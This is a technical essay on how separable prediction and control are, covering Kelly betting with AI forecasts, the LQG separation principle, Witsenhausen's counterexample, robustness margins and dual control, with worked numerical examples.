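# How separable prediction and control are when a forecaster is turned into an agent

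## Forecasters, agents and what separating them means

Prediction means assigning probabilities to what nobody has observed yet, as a weather service does, and control means choosing actions to make something happen. An autopilot controls, but it also needs predictions, because choosing a rudder angle requires predicting roughly where each angle leads. Since the 1950s, control theorists have studied when an engineer can design the predicting and acting parts of a machine separately and still end up with the best possible machine. The same question now applies to AI systems, which developers often train first to predict and then use for tasks.

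A *forecaster* is a system that outputs probabilities of future observations and does not itself choose actions to reach a goal. Suppose a forecaster gives a bill a 60 percent chance of passing this year. On a prediction market, where people trade contracts on future events, a contract that pays 1 if the bill passes and nothing otherwise costs 0.50. The forecaster outputs the probability 0.60 but does not decide whether to buy the contract.

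Now hand that number to someone who wants a sum of money to grow over many such bets. The Kelly rule, which John Kelly published in 1956, sets the stake: bet the fraction $f$ of the bankroll that maximises the expected logarithm of wealth. With forecast $p$ and price $q$, a stake of $f$ buys $f/q$ contracts per unit of bankroll. Wealth changes by a factor of $1-f+f/q$ if the bill passes and $1-f$ if it fails, so the quantity to maximise is

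$$p\,\ln(1-f+f/q)+(1-p)\,\ln(1-f).$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives the form of the rule that appears in Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock (2012), in *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors*:

$$f=\frac{p-q}{1-q}=\frac{0.60-0.50}{1-0.50}=0.20.$$

One line of arithmetic has turned the forecaster into a bettor who stakes 20 percent of the bankroll. The bankroll grows by 20 percent if the bill passes and shrinks by 20 percent if it fails, and the expected growth is about 2 percent per bet.

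The bet contains every part of an agent. The *objective* is the quantity to minimise or maximise, here the logarithm of wealth. The *world model* takes a proposed action as input and predicts what follows from it. Here it combines the forecast with the payout rule to predict that a 20 percent stake will multiply wealth by 1.2 with probability 0.60 and by 0.8 with probability 0.40. A *planner* uses a world model and an objective to search over possible actions and pick one. The search above used calculus, but a program that tried every stake from 0 to 100 percent would find the same answer. A *policy* is a rule, such as the Kelly formula, that maps what the system has observed so far to an action. The *belief state* is the probability distribution over the hidden state of the world given all past observations and actions. The hidden state here is whether the bill will pass, so the belief state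 is 0.60 for yes and 0.40 for no.

### Why the bet is an easy case

The action and the objective are both given in advance. The bet does not affect the outcome, since legislators do not vote according to one trader's position, so the 0.60 probability holds whatever the stake. Placing the bet also yields no information about the bill.

Beygelzimer and colleagues show that a Kelly bettor's wealth after any run of bets equals the starting wealth times $e^{L_m-L}$. Here $L$ is the total log loss of the bettor's forecasts (the sum of minus the logarithm of the probability given to what happened) and $L_m$ is the same sum for the market's prices. Log loss is a standard training target for forecasters, including language models. Training a Kelly bettor's forecasts for accuracy is therefore the same as training them for wealth, an equivalence that few control problems have.

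The stake still depends on the bettor's objective. A bettor who wants the highest expected profit, regardless of growth, should stake the entire bankroll on the same forecast, and over many such gambles will almost surely go bankrupt. A cautious bettor who stakes a quarter of the Kelly amount puts down 5 percent, the full Kelly stake for a forecast of 52.5 percent. A single forecast of 60 percent is therefore compatible with stakes of 5 percent, 20 percent (full Kelly) and 100 percent.

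The Kelly rule also assumes the forecast is exactly right. If the true chance is 55 percent, a 20 percent stake produces no growth, even though the forecaster was right that the contract was cheap. A 10 percent stake would have earned half a percent a bet. In *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?*, Gu, Kagan and colleagues (2026) applied several staking rules to 94,453 archived forecasts by 18 AI models. Their figures imply that full Kelly staking lost nearly the whole bankroll for Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Fable 5, although both had forecast more accurately than the market. A rule that sizes each position in proportion to the gap between forecast and price earned 39 and 29 percent on the same forecasts, in a simulation where orders do not move prices. That rule is also one line of arithmetic, so turning forecasts into bets still takes little computation, but the returns depend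 heavily on which rule is used.

*Beyond Forecasting* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) isolated the same effect by holding the forecasts fixed and varying only the trading policy, which "formalizes which action follows from a forecast". Returns ranged from −55.5 to +15.9 percent. The archive has only 59 decisions, and its forecasts were poor. Their Brier score (the mean squared error of the probabilities, where lower is better) was 0.329, while answering 50 percent every time would score 0.25. The highest return may well be luck. The spread in returns is harder to dismiss, because every policy used the same forecasts and so forecasting skill can't explain it.

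A system that forecasts well does not reliably stake well when it chooses both the forecast and the stake. *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (2026) reports a betting test of four language models. Grok's stakes closely tracked its confidence (a correlation of 0.85), while Claude's fell slightly as its confidence rose (−0.20), because it bet most on long shots against the market.

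Another result is weaker evidence on this point than it seems. In *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, Yang, Mahns and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-5 had a Brier score of 0.184 against the market's 0.187 but got back only 0.943 for each unit staked. The two scores are within each other's margin of error, so GPT-5 had no clear lead in accuracy to turn into profit. It also did not choose its stakes, because the researchers' fixed rule put one unit on every market. A forecaster can also profit without being more accurate than the market. Gu and colleagues give the case of an event with a true chance of 60 percent, a price of 0.50 and a forecast of 90 percent. The forecast is further from the truth than the price is, but it still favors the right side of the bet, and each contract earns 0.10 on average. In their simulation, GPT-5.5 under one of its prompts scored worse than the market and still returned 16.8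 percent.

### What a forecaster lacks in general

Outside the betting example, anyone building an agent around a forecaster has to supply several things that the bet already provided.

- An action interface, meaning a set of possible actions and a means of carrying them out. To make language models into traders, the builders of *Prediction Arena* (2026) gave them tools for buying contracts on either side of a market, for searching the web, and for keeping notes from one trading cycle to the next.
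- Predictions conditional on actions. The 60 percent averages over whatever lobbying is likely to take place. It does not answer how the chance changes if a particular donor calls the committee chair tomorrow. Even the bet needs such predictions once it is large, because a big order uses up the cheapest offers and raises the price the bettor pays. Gu and colleagues subtract this from profit as a separate "liquidity loss".
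- An objective, including an attitude to risk.
- A search procedure. One stake is a calculus exercise. Ten possible actions a day for ten days make ten billion sequences, and that is before allowing later actions to depend on what turns up in between.
- A way to gather missing information, and a memory to keep it in.

The last item matters for forecasting itself. In *ForecastGym*, Tao, Li and Fan (2026) treat a forecast as a function of the question, the evidence retrieved at that moment, and whatever the system carries over from earlier. They recorded what four search services returned for 150 market questions that were still open, and later gave those saved results to language models. Switching the search service changed a model's Brier score by up to 0.043, more than the spread across the four models tested. Where models did much worse than the market, public information missing from the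 evidence accounted for nearly three times as much of the gap as misreading the evidence did.

This somewhat blurs the definition of a forecaster. Choosing what to look up is an action, so a forecaster with a search tool already contains a small policy whose objective is accuracy. Tao and colleagues separate searching from forecasting by having a different model write the search queries, so that the forecasting models only read. Most deployed forecasting systems do not make this separation, and they can fairly be considered agents that act in a narrow domain and have almost no effect on the world.

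### Three questions that "separable" can mean

In control theory, *separation* means that an optimal controller can consist of an estimator followed by a control law, each designed independently of the other. Authors use the word more loosely, to refer to at least three different questions.

In a very wide range of problems, the optimal policy depends on the past only through the belief state. A bettor who has followed the bill through months of news needs only the 0.60 forecast, the price and the bankroll, not the order in which the news arrived. The standard model of acting with incomplete information is the partially observable Markov decision process, in which a hidden state changes with each action and the controller sees only noisy observations of it. *Sub-optimality bounds for certainty equivalent policies in partially observed systems* (Bozkurt, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) restates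 the classical result that the belief state is a sufficient statistic in such problems, so once the controller has it, the rest of the history adds nothing useful. *Sensor Management in Multi-Stage Stochastic Control Problems with Imperfect State Information* (2025) accordingly splits the controller into an "estimation policy", which turns the history into a probability distribution, and an "actuation policy", which turns the distribution into an action.

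The estimator in this arrangement doesn't need the objective as an input, but it does need the controller's actions. Baltieri and Buckley (2018), in *The modularity of action and perception revisited*, list this among the conditions for separation and point out that without it the estimates quickly become imprecise, because the estimator cannot correct for changes that the system itself caused. The controller depends more strongly on the estimator. An optimal control law has to account for how each action will affect later estimates, so its designer cannot ignore the estimator.

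A stricter condition is that the policy depends only on a point estimate, a single best guess at the hidden state. *Certainty equivalence* means acting as if that guess were true. This is optimal in the well-known case of linear dynamics, quadratic costs and Gaussian noise. The textbook *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) notes that in this case the engineer computes the estimator and the control law from largely different data. Certainty equivalence works badly for the bet. The best single guess is that the bill will pass, so a bettor who treats this as certain stakes everything and has a 40 percent chance of losing it.

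Certainty equivalence also fails when information is for sale. Suppose contracts on either side of the vote cost 0.50 and the bettor can buy a report that reveals the outcome. With the report, the bettor can stake the whole bankroll and double it. The report is therefore worth up to 49 percent of the bankroll to a Kelly bettor with a belief of 0.60. It is worth nothing to a certainty-equivalent bettor, who already treats the likelier outcome as certain. Bozkurt and colleagues observe more generally that when a controller can pay to reveal the true state, a certainty-equivalent policy never does. When such a report is available, prediction and control can therefore be separated if the forecaster passes on its full belief state, but not if it passes on only a point estimate.

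This is also why two papers can seem to contradict each other when both are right. *Sensor Management in Multi-Stage Stochastic Control Problems* says the separation principle holds when the estimate is the full distribution. *A Pontryagin Maximum Principle on the Belief Space for Continuous-Time Optimal Control* (2025) says separation fails when there is a dual effect, meaning that an action affects how accurately the controller will know things later. With a dual effect, the belief state is still sufficient for choosing actions, but the estimator and the control law can no longer be designed independently.

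The remaining question is about training: can a developer build the predictor without knowing the objective, and how much further data, training and computation does control then need? For simple bets the answer is remarkably favourable. *Omnipredictors* (2021) introduced the idea of a single predictor that serves a whole class of loss functions without anyone going back to the data. For each loss $\ell$, a fixed function converts a predicted probability $v$ into the action that would be best if $v$ were true:

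$$k_\ell(v)=\arg\min_a\ \mathbb{E}_{y\sim \mathrm{Ber}(v)}\,[\ell(a,y)],$$

where $y$ is 1 with probability $v$ and 0 otherwise. The Kelly formula has exactly this form, with minus the logarithm of wealth as the loss. A predictor that knew the true probabilities would obviously serve every objective. The surprise is that an imperfect one can do nearly as well as the best rule from a chosen comparison class, for every loss at once. Okoroafor, Kleinberg and Kim (2025), in *Near-Optimal Algorithms for Omniprediction*, brought the price down to almost nothing. An earlier method needed a number of examples that grew as $1/\varepsilon^{10}$ for an error of $\varepsilon$. Theirs needs about as many as training for one known loss, which grows as $1/\varepsilon^{2}$.

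Whether a forecaster can be trained without knowing the agent's objective depends on the training target. *U-Calibration* (Kleinberg, Paes Leme and colleagues, 2023) studies a forecaster whose predictions go to an agent with an unknown utility function. The agent takes the best action assuming each forecast is correct. The paper proves that optimising forecasts for one score, such as the Brier score, cannot guarantee good results for every possible agent. Calibrated forecasts, in which events given a 30 percent chance happen about 30 percent of the time, do guarantee this, as do forecasts that meet a weaker condition that is faster to learn. Whatever the training target, the agent's action in this setting depends on the past only through the forecast, so the answer to the belief-state question is trivially yes.

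These theorems are about one-shot decisions on yes-or-no events, and in the game that Kleinberg and colleagues analyse, the outcomes are fixed before the agent acts. The theorems therefore apply to betting on the bill but not to lobbying for it. Once actions change what happens next, the predictor needs data on their effects, and computing a good policy becomes a separate difficulty. Bozkurt and colleagues note that finding an optimal policy for a partially observable process is PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory and no limit on time. Finding an approximately optimal policy is also PSPACE-hard. A developer could therefore have a perfect world model, trained with no objective in mind, and a belief state that summarises everything relevant, and still have most of the work of finding a good policy left to do. These hardness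 results describe the worst case, and many practical problems are far easier.

For AI, the practical question is whether turning a purely predictive system into an agent is a small step. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) describes today's language-model agents as systems that developers first optimise to predict text and then place inside a program that supplies tools, memory, permissions and a stopping rule. If that step is small, anyone with a strong forecaster very nearly has an agent, and proposals to make AI safer by keeping it non-agentic offer less protection than they appear to. If it is large, much of what makes an agent capable or dangerous comes from parts that someone has to add on purpose.

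## When estimation and control separate exactly

For one important class of control problems, an engineer can design the estimating and acting parts entirely separately and lose nothing. In the *linear-quadratic-Gaussian* (LQG) problem, a hidden state $x_t$ responds linearly to its own previous value and to the action $u_t$, and a sensor returns a noisy linear reading $y_t$:

$$x_{t+1}=Ax_t+Bu_t+w_t,\qquad y_t=Cx_t+v_t.$$

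The noises $w_t$ and $v_t$ are independent draws from Gaussian (bell-curve) distributions. The objective is to minimise the long-run average of $x_t^\top Qx_t+u_t^\top Ru_t$, which penalises the state's distance from zero and the effort of moving it. A ship's autopilot roughly fits this description. The state is the heading error and its rate of change, the action is the rudder angle, and the compass is noisy.

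Rabi, Ramesh and Johansson (2014), in *Separated design of encoder and controller for networked linear quadratic optimal control*, describe the classical solution as a pair of policies. The first, the *Kalman filter*, computes the estimate of the state with the least mean squared error, given the readings so far. The second, the *linear-quadratic regulator*, chooses the control as if that estimate were the state itself.

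### A worked example

Suppose the state is a single number, such as a boat's distance in metres from a marked line. Each minute the boat drifts at random, the crew pushes it by $u_t$, and a crude sensor reports its position:

$$x_{t+1}=x_t+u_t+w_t,\qquad y_t=x_t+v_t.$$

Both noises have variance 1 and the cost per minute is $x_t^2+u_t^2$.

Start with the regulator, and pretend the crew can see $x$ exactly. Guess that the cost-to-go is $Sx^2$ plus a constant. The best push then minimises $x^2+u^2+S(x+u)^2$, which gives $u=-Lx$ with $L=S/(S+1)$. Substituting this push back in, the guess is consistent only if

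$$S=1+\frac{S}{S+1},\quad\text{that is,}\quad S^2=S+1.$$

$S$ is 1.618 (the golden ratio) and the control gain $L$ is 0.618. Each minute's drift adds $S$ times its variance to the expected future cost, so the average cost when the state is known is 1.618.

Now the filter. Let $P$ be the variance of the crew's uncertainty about $x$ just before a reading. The filter moves its estimate towards the reading by a fraction $K=P/(P+1)$ of the gap between them, and the variance falls to $P/(P+1)$. Drift then adds 1, so in the long run

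$$P=1+\frac{P}{P+1}.$$

This is the same equation. The variance before a reading is 1.618, and the filter gain $K$ and the variance after a reading, $\Sigma$, are both 0.618.

The match is no accident. In the general problem, $S$ and $P$ are matrices that solve a pair of *Riccati equations*,

$$S=Q+A^\top SA-A^\top SB(R+B^\top SB)^{-1}B^\top SA,$$
$$P=W+APA^\top-APC^\top(V+CPC^\top)^{-1}CPA^\top,$$

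where $W$ and $V$ are the variances of the drift and the sensor noise. Swapping costs for variances and transposing the matrices turns one equation into the other. The regulator's equation contains no noise variances and the filter's contains no costs. Both contain $A$, so the two designers still need the same model of how the state moves.

It remains to show that joining the two parts is optimal. For any $x$ and $u$ at all,

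$$x^2+u^2+S(x+u)^2=Sx^2+(S+1)(u+Lx)^2.$$

Add this up over many minutes. The $Sx^2$ terms cancel from one minute to the next, the drift contributes $S$ each minute, and what remains is

$$\text{average cost}=S+(S+1)\,\mathbb E\big[(u+Lx)^2\big].$$

The first term is the 1.618 that drift adds even when the crew knows $x$ exactly. The second is the loss added when the crew can't observe $x$. The push that minimises it is $-L\hat x$, where $\hat x$ is the filter's estimate. The second term is then $(S+1)L^2\Sigma$, which is 0.618 because $(S+1)L^2$ equals 1. The total is 2.236.

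There is one possible escape. The crew might accept a worse push now in order to have a better estimate later. In this problem that never helps, because the estimation error $e_t=x_t-\hat x_t$ follows

$$e_{t+1}=(1-K)(e_t+w_t)-Kv_{t+1},$$

and $u$ does not appear. The filter receives every push and subtracts its effect exactly, so no push makes the boat easier or harder to locate. Since the argument covers every policy, nonlinear ones included, no controller can beat 2.236.

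Changing one half of the problem now leaves the other half alone:

| Sensor noise variance | Cost weight on $u^2$ | Filter gain $K$ | Control gain $L$ | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.618 | 0.618 | 1.618 + 0.618 = 2.236 |
| 6 | 1 | 0.333 | 0.618 | 1.618 + 2 = 3.618 |
| 1 | 6 | 0.618 | 0.333 | 3 + 0.618 = 3.618 |
| 6 | 6 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 3 + 2 = 5 |

When the sensor is worse, the filter gives each reading less weight, but the crew pushes just as hard for a given estimate. Penalizing pushes more heavily makes the crew push less and doesn't change the filter. Someone could therefore build the filter before anyone decided what the boat was for.

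### Separation without certainty equivalence, and the reverse

Separation means designing the estimator and controller independently, while certainty equivalence means acting on a point estimate as if it were true. Either can hold without the other, but they are easy to confuse because both hold in the LQG problem.

To see separation without certainty equivalence, replace the marked line with a quay. The crew has one push left, and each metre past the quay costs three times as much as each metre short of it. The cheapest plan leaves a 25 percent chance of overshooting, which means aiming 0.674 standard deviations short. With the first sensor in the table, the final position has a variance of 0.618 + 1 and the crew should aim 0.86 metres short. With the noisier sensor, it should aim 1.17 metres short. The filter is the same as before and the aiming rule works with any sensor, so the design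 still separates. But the rule needs the variance as well as the estimate, and a crew that treated the estimate as true would aim straight at the quay. (Over many pushes, a cost like this one generally makes the best law depend on how accurate later estimates will be, so even this separation is special to the last push.)

The reverse case comes from control over a network, where an encoder at the sensor has to compress its data to fit a limited channel. Rabi and colleagues prove that if the designer can choose the encoder and the controller freely, certainty-equivalent control, which acts on a point estimate, is optimal. But the best encoder minimises a weighted sum of squared estimation errors whose weights come from the control cost, so whoever designs the encoder has to know the control objective. This design need not be optimal if the controller has to hold each action fixed for a stretch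 of time or choose it from a restricted set.

### What survives with one controller and a full memory

The sufficiency of the belief state survives far outside the LQG problem. It requires a single controller that remembers all its observations and actions, and an objective that is an expected sum of costs. After an action $u$ and a new reading $y$, Bayes' rule gives the new belief from the old one:

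$$b'(x')\;\propto\;p(y\mid x')\sum_x p(x'\mid x,u)\,b(x).$$

The belief and the next action together fix the expected cost of that action and the probability of every possible next reading, and so the probability of every possible next belief. Two different histories that lead to the same belief therefore have the same future. Working backwards from the last step, the cost-to-go depends on the belief alone:

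$$V_t(b)=\min_u\Big\{\sum_x b(x)\,c(x,u)+\mathbb E\big[V_{t+1}(b')\mid b,u\big]\Big\}.$$

None of this requires linearity, Gaussian noise or a quadratic cost. The estimator can be designed without knowing the costs, because they don't appear in the update rule. But designing the controller requires the sensor model, because the expectation over $b'$ depends on it.

The drawback is that the belief can be very large. In the LQG problem, the belief is always Gaussian and its variance follows a schedule the engineer can compute in advance, so only the estimate depends on the observations. In general, the belief is an entire distribution. For a hidden state made of 20 yes-or-no facts, it consists of more than a million probabilities, and the control law has to assign an action to every possible combination of them. Computing such a law is often intractable.

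### Linearity

Gaussian noise is the least important assumption behind the LQG result. The cost-splitting argument uses only means and variances, so certainty equivalence still holds under other noise distributions, as Rabi and colleagues point out. With non-Gaussian noise, the best estimate is no longer the output of a Kalman filter and may be much harder to compute.

Linearity matters more. Suppose the boat's sensor reports only which side of the line the boat is on. If the crew's belief is centred ten metres to the right of the line with a variance of 1, the next report will almost certainly be "right", and the crew will learn almost nothing from it. If the crew first pushes the boat until the belief is centred on the line, the same report cuts the variance from 1 to 0.36. The cost formula from the worked example still holds, but its estimation term now depends on the pushes, so $-L\hat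 x$ may no longer be the best push. Rabi and colleagues confirm that separated designs can be suboptimal with a nonlinear sensor, even when the dynamics are linear, the noise is Gaussian and the cost is quadratic.

Nonlinear dynamics cause a more basic problem. If a robot is equally likely to have passed an obstacle on the left or the right, the average of its possible positions is inside the obstacle, so no sensible controller would treat that average as the robot's actual position.

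### Quadratic cost and attitude to risk

The average cost treats a run of disasters as acceptable if enough good runs offset it. *Risk-sensitive* control penalises variation between runs by putting the total cost in an exponent:

$$\text{minimise}\quad\frac{2}{\theta T}\,\log\mathbb E\exp\Big(\frac{\theta}{2}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(x_t^2+u_t^2)\Big).$$

As $\theta$ approaches zero this becomes the ordinary average cost, while a larger $\theta$ puts more weight on the worst runs. The optimal law is still linear, but the designs of the estimator and the controller now depend on each other.

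Take the boat with $\theta=0.1$. If the crew can see the state, the equation for $S$ becomes

$$S=1+\frac{S}{1+(1-\theta W)S},$$

where $W$ is the variance of the drift. With $W=1$ the control gain rises from 0.618 to 0.667, and with $W=2$ it rises to 0.725. In the ordinary problem the drift's variance has no effect on the gain at all. When the state is hidden, the filter's equation changes in the same way, except that $\theta$ multiplies the cost weight on $x^2$ instead of the drift's variance. The filter gain is then 0.625, and doubling that cost weight moves it to 0.633. The estimator's designer now needs to know the objective.

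An exponential turns a sum of costs into a product, so past costs no longer drop out of the decision. Those costs are uncertain because the state was hidden. The ordinary belief state is therefore not enough, and the controller has to carry a reweighted distribution that gives states implying high past costs more weight than their probability.

At $\theta=0.1$ these shifts are small, and a designer who ignored them would lose little. They grow with $\theta$. Above $\theta=0.5$, no controller can keep the expected exponential finite over a long enough run, even if it observes the full state.

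### Giving the estimator the actions

The filter in the worked example subtracts the effect of each push, so it needs a copy of the actions. Baltieri and Buckley argue that this requirement is all-or-nothing, unlike linearity and Gaussian noise, which can hold approximately.

The exact theorem fails if the filter leaves out the actions, but how much that matters depends on the system. Suppose the boat's filter keeps its gain of 0.618 but wrongly assumes that nobody is pushing. The variance of its error rises from 0.618 to 0.755, and the average cost rises from 2.236 to 2.373, or 6 percent. With the noisier sensor, the filter relies more on its own predictions, so leaving out the pushes does more harm, and the cost rises from 3.618 to 4.936, or 36 percent.

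An estimator that contained a copy of the control law could also compute the actions itself, since it has the readings they depend on. But then changing the control law would require rebuilding the estimator, which defeats the purpose of designing them separately.

### A single memory: Witsenhausen's counterexample

The most surprising failure of separation comes from splitting the memory. Witsenhausen (1968), in *A Counterexample in Stochastic Optimum Control*, observed that theorists had proved linear laws optimal only for actions "generated by a single station which has perfect memory". He then built a small linear-quadratic-Gaussian problem to show that this condition matters. The initial state $x_0$ is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance $\sigma^2$.

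1. Controller 1 observes $x_0$ exactly and chooses $u_1$. The state moves to $x_1=x_0+u_1$, at a cost of $k^2u_1^2$.
2. Controller 2 observes only $y=x_1+v$, where $v$ is Gaussian noise with variance 1, and chooses $u_2$ for free. The state ends at $x_2=x_1-u_2$, at a cost of $x_2^2$.

The pair of controllers should minimise

$$\mathbb E\big[k^2u_1^2+(x_1-u_2)^2\big].$$

Controller 1 has perfect information but is penalized for acting, while Controller 2 has poor information but can act without penalty. *A Multistage Extension of Witsenhausen's Counterexample with Linear Signaling* (Zhu and Başar, 2026) shows that the problem would be trivial if the controllers shared a memory. Controller 1 would do nothing, Controller 2 would look up $x_0$ and cancel it, and the total penalty would be zero.

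If the controllers share no memory and Controller 1 does nothing, the lowest cost Controller 2 can achieve at the standard values $\sigma=5$ and $k=0.2$ is 0.9615. The best pair of linear laws achieves 0.96, so linear action by Controller 1 barely reduces the cost. Two linear laws for Controller 1 reach this minimum, one cancelling about 4 percent of the state and the other about 96 percent.

Suppose Controller 1 moves the state to $+4$ if $x_0$ is positive and to $-4$ if it is negative. Controller 2 then needs only the sign of $y$. The average cost of moving the state is $0.04\,(41-40\sqrt{2/\pi})$, or about 0.363. Controller 2 picks the wrong sign only when the noise exceeds four standard deviations, which adds less than 0.011 to the average cost. The total is below 0.3742, so this crude nonlinear rule has less than 40 percent of the cost of the best linear rule.

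Controller 1's action moves the state and also sends Controller 2 a message that the noise can hardly corrupt. The estimator and the control law can't be designed separately, because the control law determines the distribution of $x_1$, which the estimator depends on. Controller 2's best estimate of $x_1$ is a fixed fraction of $y$ if Controller 1's law is linear, but it is $4\tanh(4y)$ if Controller 1 uses the two levels.

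Using more levels lowers the cost further. *Iterative Source–Channel Coding Approach to Witsenhausen's Counterexample* (Kron, Gattami and colleagues, 2012) reports a lowest cost of 0.167, a record at the time. *The Exact Boundary of Linear Optimality in Witsenhausen's Counterexample* (Lu and Li, 2026) reports 0.174 for the same parameters, from a broader search over many parameter values.

| Arrangement ($\sigma=5$, $k=0.2$) | Cost |
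|---|---|
| Controller 1 does nothing | 0.9615 |
| Best linear laws | 0.96 |
| Witsenhausen's two levels, $\pm5$ | 0.404 |
| Best two levels, near $\pm4$ | 0.365 |
| Search by Lu and Li | 0.174 |
| Search by Kron and colleagues | 0.167 |
| Shared memory | 0 |

As of late 2026, nobody has found the optimal law for these standard values. Lu and Li's proof of exactly where linear laws are optimal helps explain why. If $\sigma$ is at most ½, linear laws are optimal for every $k$. For larger $\sigma$, they are optimal exactly when $k$ is at or above a threshold that rises towards 2 as $\sigma$ grows. In that region the optimal pair is unique, and its one unknown number is the root of a simple equation.

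Below the threshold, every optimal law for Controller 1 is nonlinear and none is "tame". Tame functions include any function built piecewise from finitely many polynomials, roots, exponentials and logarithms. Under an optimal law, the ratio $x_1/x_0$ has no limit as $x_0$ grows, which is impossible for a tame function. At $\sigma=5$ the threshold is about 1.98, so the standard example with $k=0.2$ is far inside the nonlinear region. The proof rules out an ordinary formula for the exact optimum, but simple laws could still come very close to it, and a good staircase law may be enough in practice.

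Numerical methods therefore remain the main tool. Telsang, Djouadi and Charalambous (2025), in *General Decentralized Stochastic Optimal Control via Change of Measure*, reduce the problem to two coupled integral equations, which require each controller's law to be the best reply to the other's. Solving them numerically, they also find that linear laws are optimal for some parameters and nonlinear laws are better for others. However, two laws can be best replies to each other without being jointly optimal, so a solution of the equations may not be the best one. The best linear pair is one such solution, with a cost of 0.96.

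Either of two changes to the problem makes linear laws optimal again. The first gives each controller the information of every earlier controller whose actions affect what it observes. Lu and Li credit Ho and Chu with proving that linear laws are then optimal. The second removes any product of the two decisions from the cost. Bansal and Basar (1987), in *Stochastic Teams with Nonclassical Information Revisited*, showed that this is sufficient for a family of problems that includes Witsenhausen's. Witsenhausen's original cost contains such a product, because squaring $x_0+u_1-u_2$ produces a term in $u_1u_2$.

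The counterexample also applies to a single controller that forgets its observations between steps, because such a controller is mathematically the same as two controllers. In longer chains of this kind, a small change in the problem can call for a completely different division of labour, even when the signalling laws have to be linear. Zhu and Başar studied three controllers in a row and found three competing solutions: cancel the state at once, leave nearly everything to the last controller, or share the work along the chain. As the variance of the initial state rises, the best solution jumps from cancelling to sharing at about 21.9, then to leaving nearly everything to the last controller at about 28.2.

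### When the model is wrong

Even when all its assumptions hold, the LQG theorem guarantees the lowest average cost only under the designer's model. It guarantees nothing if that model is slightly off. Engineers measure tolerance to such errors with stability margins. The gain margin is the factor by which an actuator's real effect can differ from its modelled effect before the system becomes unstable. The phase margin is the corresponding allowance for delay.

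When the full state is measured, the continuous-time regulator has guaranteed stability margins. The system remains stable if its actuator is half as strong as the model assumes, or stronger by any factor. It also tolerates 60 degrees of extra phase lag. *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* (Doyle, 1978) shows that no such margins are guaranteed when an optimal filter estimates the state.

Doyle proved this with an unstable system that has only two state variables. Write $q$ for the weight on the state in the cost and $s$ for the strength of the random disturbances. The optimal design becomes unstable once the actuator is stronger than modelled by the fraction

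$$\frac{1}{(2+\sqrt{4+q})(2+\sqrt{4+s})}.$$

The filter and the regulator are each the best possible for their own task, but with $q=s=1$ the combination fails if the actuator is 5.6 percent too strong. With both parameters at 10,000, an excess of about 0.01 percent is enough, and this margin shrinks towards zero as $q$ and $s$ grow.

Doyle's result rules out a general guarantee of robustness, but many individual designs are robust. The boat's controller, for example, remains stable with an actuator up to six times as strong as modelled. Neither Riccati equation shows whether a given design is robust, so someone has to test the assembled loop.

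A standard remedy is to design the filter as if extra noise entered through the actuator. The filter then relies less on the model's prediction of the actions' effects. Its estimates are less accurate if the model is right, but in many systems the loop regains most of the regulator's tolerance. The engineer has to consider the estimator and the controller together to choose how much noise to assume.

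## When acting changes what can be known

In the linear-quadratic-Gaussian problem, no push makes the boat easier or harder to locate, so the crew can choose a push without considering what they will learn from it. Many other controllers must account for how their actions affect what they can learn. For example, a driver on a cold morning might tap the brakes on an empty stretch of road. The car doesn't need to slow down there, but the driver learns how slippery the road is, which matters at the next bend.

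The Soviet engineer Alexander Feldbaum described this situation in 1960 and 1961 and named it *dual control*. An action steers the system and can also probe it, producing information that later actions can use. *Caution, Probing, and the Value of Information* (Bar-Shalom and Tse, 1976) uses Feldbaum's term *dual effect* for this combination.

To state this formally, write $\hat x_k$ for the mean of the hidden state $x_k$ given all readings $y^k$ so far and all earlier actions $u^{k-1}$. The variance of the remaining error is

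$$\Sigma_k=\mathbb E\big[(x_k-\hat x_k)(x_k-\hat x_k)^\top\mid y^k,u^{k-1}\big].$$

The control has no dual effect of second order if the error variance $\Sigma_k$ does not depend on the earlier actions. The boat's filter meets this condition. The definitions for higher orders use higher moments of the error instead of the variance.

The definition also covers control of a system whose parameters are unknown. If the crew does not know how strong its engine is, it can treat the strength as a hidden state that never changes. Learning the model and locating the boat then become one estimation problem. *Dual Control for Approximate Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (Klenske and Hennig, 2015) points out that this combined system is nonlinear even when the physical one is linear, because the effect of a push is now the unknown strength times the action. Results that rely on linearity therefore no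 longer apply.

### Ten steps with an unknown gain

A problem with one unknown number and no moving parts is enough to show the dual effect. Wang, Ju and Hjalmarsson (2026), in *Dual Effect and Certainty Equivalence Revisited for a Linear-Gaussian Dual Control Problem*, use the model

$$y_t=\theta u_t+e_t,$$

where $e_t$ is Gaussian noise with variance 1 and $\theta$ is a fixed gain that the controller does not know. Suppose the controller's initial belief about $\theta$ is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and each action costs $(u_t-\theta)^2$. A cost of this shape arises when an effort $u$, in either direction, earns $\theta u$ and costs $u^2/2$. The shortfall from the best possible result is then half of $(u-\theta)^2$.

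The belief always stays Gaussian, with some mean $m$ and variance $P$. An action $u$ has an expected cost of $(u-m)^2+P$, and after the reading the variance is

$$P'=\frac{P}{1+Pu^2}.$$

The estimate starts at 0, so a certainty-equivalent controller plays $u=0$. The reading is then pure noise, so the belief doesn't change and the controller plays 0 again. This repeats indefinitely, with a loss of 1 per step, or 10 over ten steps.

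Suppose instead that the controller's first action is $u=\sqrt2$. This has an immediate cost of $2+1=3$ and cuts the variance to $1/3$. After that, acting on the estimate adds at most $1/3$ per step, so the total cost is at most $3+9/3=6$. The actual total is lower because the estimate is almost never zero after the first action, which makes every later action informative too. The second action lowers the average variance from 0.333 to about 0.285 at no extra cost.

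Over two steps, the same probe costs 3.33 against 2 for doing nothing. In general, a single opening probe followed by certainty equivalence costs at most

$$(1+u^2)+\frac{T-1}{1+u^2}$$

over $T$ steps. This is smallest when $1+u^2=\sqrt{T-1}$, and the total is then at most $2\sqrt{T-1}$.

| Steps | No probe | Probe with $u^2=2$, at most | Best size of probe, $u^2$ | Cost with that probe, at most |
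|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 3.33 | 0 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 3.67 | 0.41 | 2.83 |
| 10 | 10 | 6 | 2 | 6 |
| 100 | 100 | 36 | 8.95 | 19.9 |

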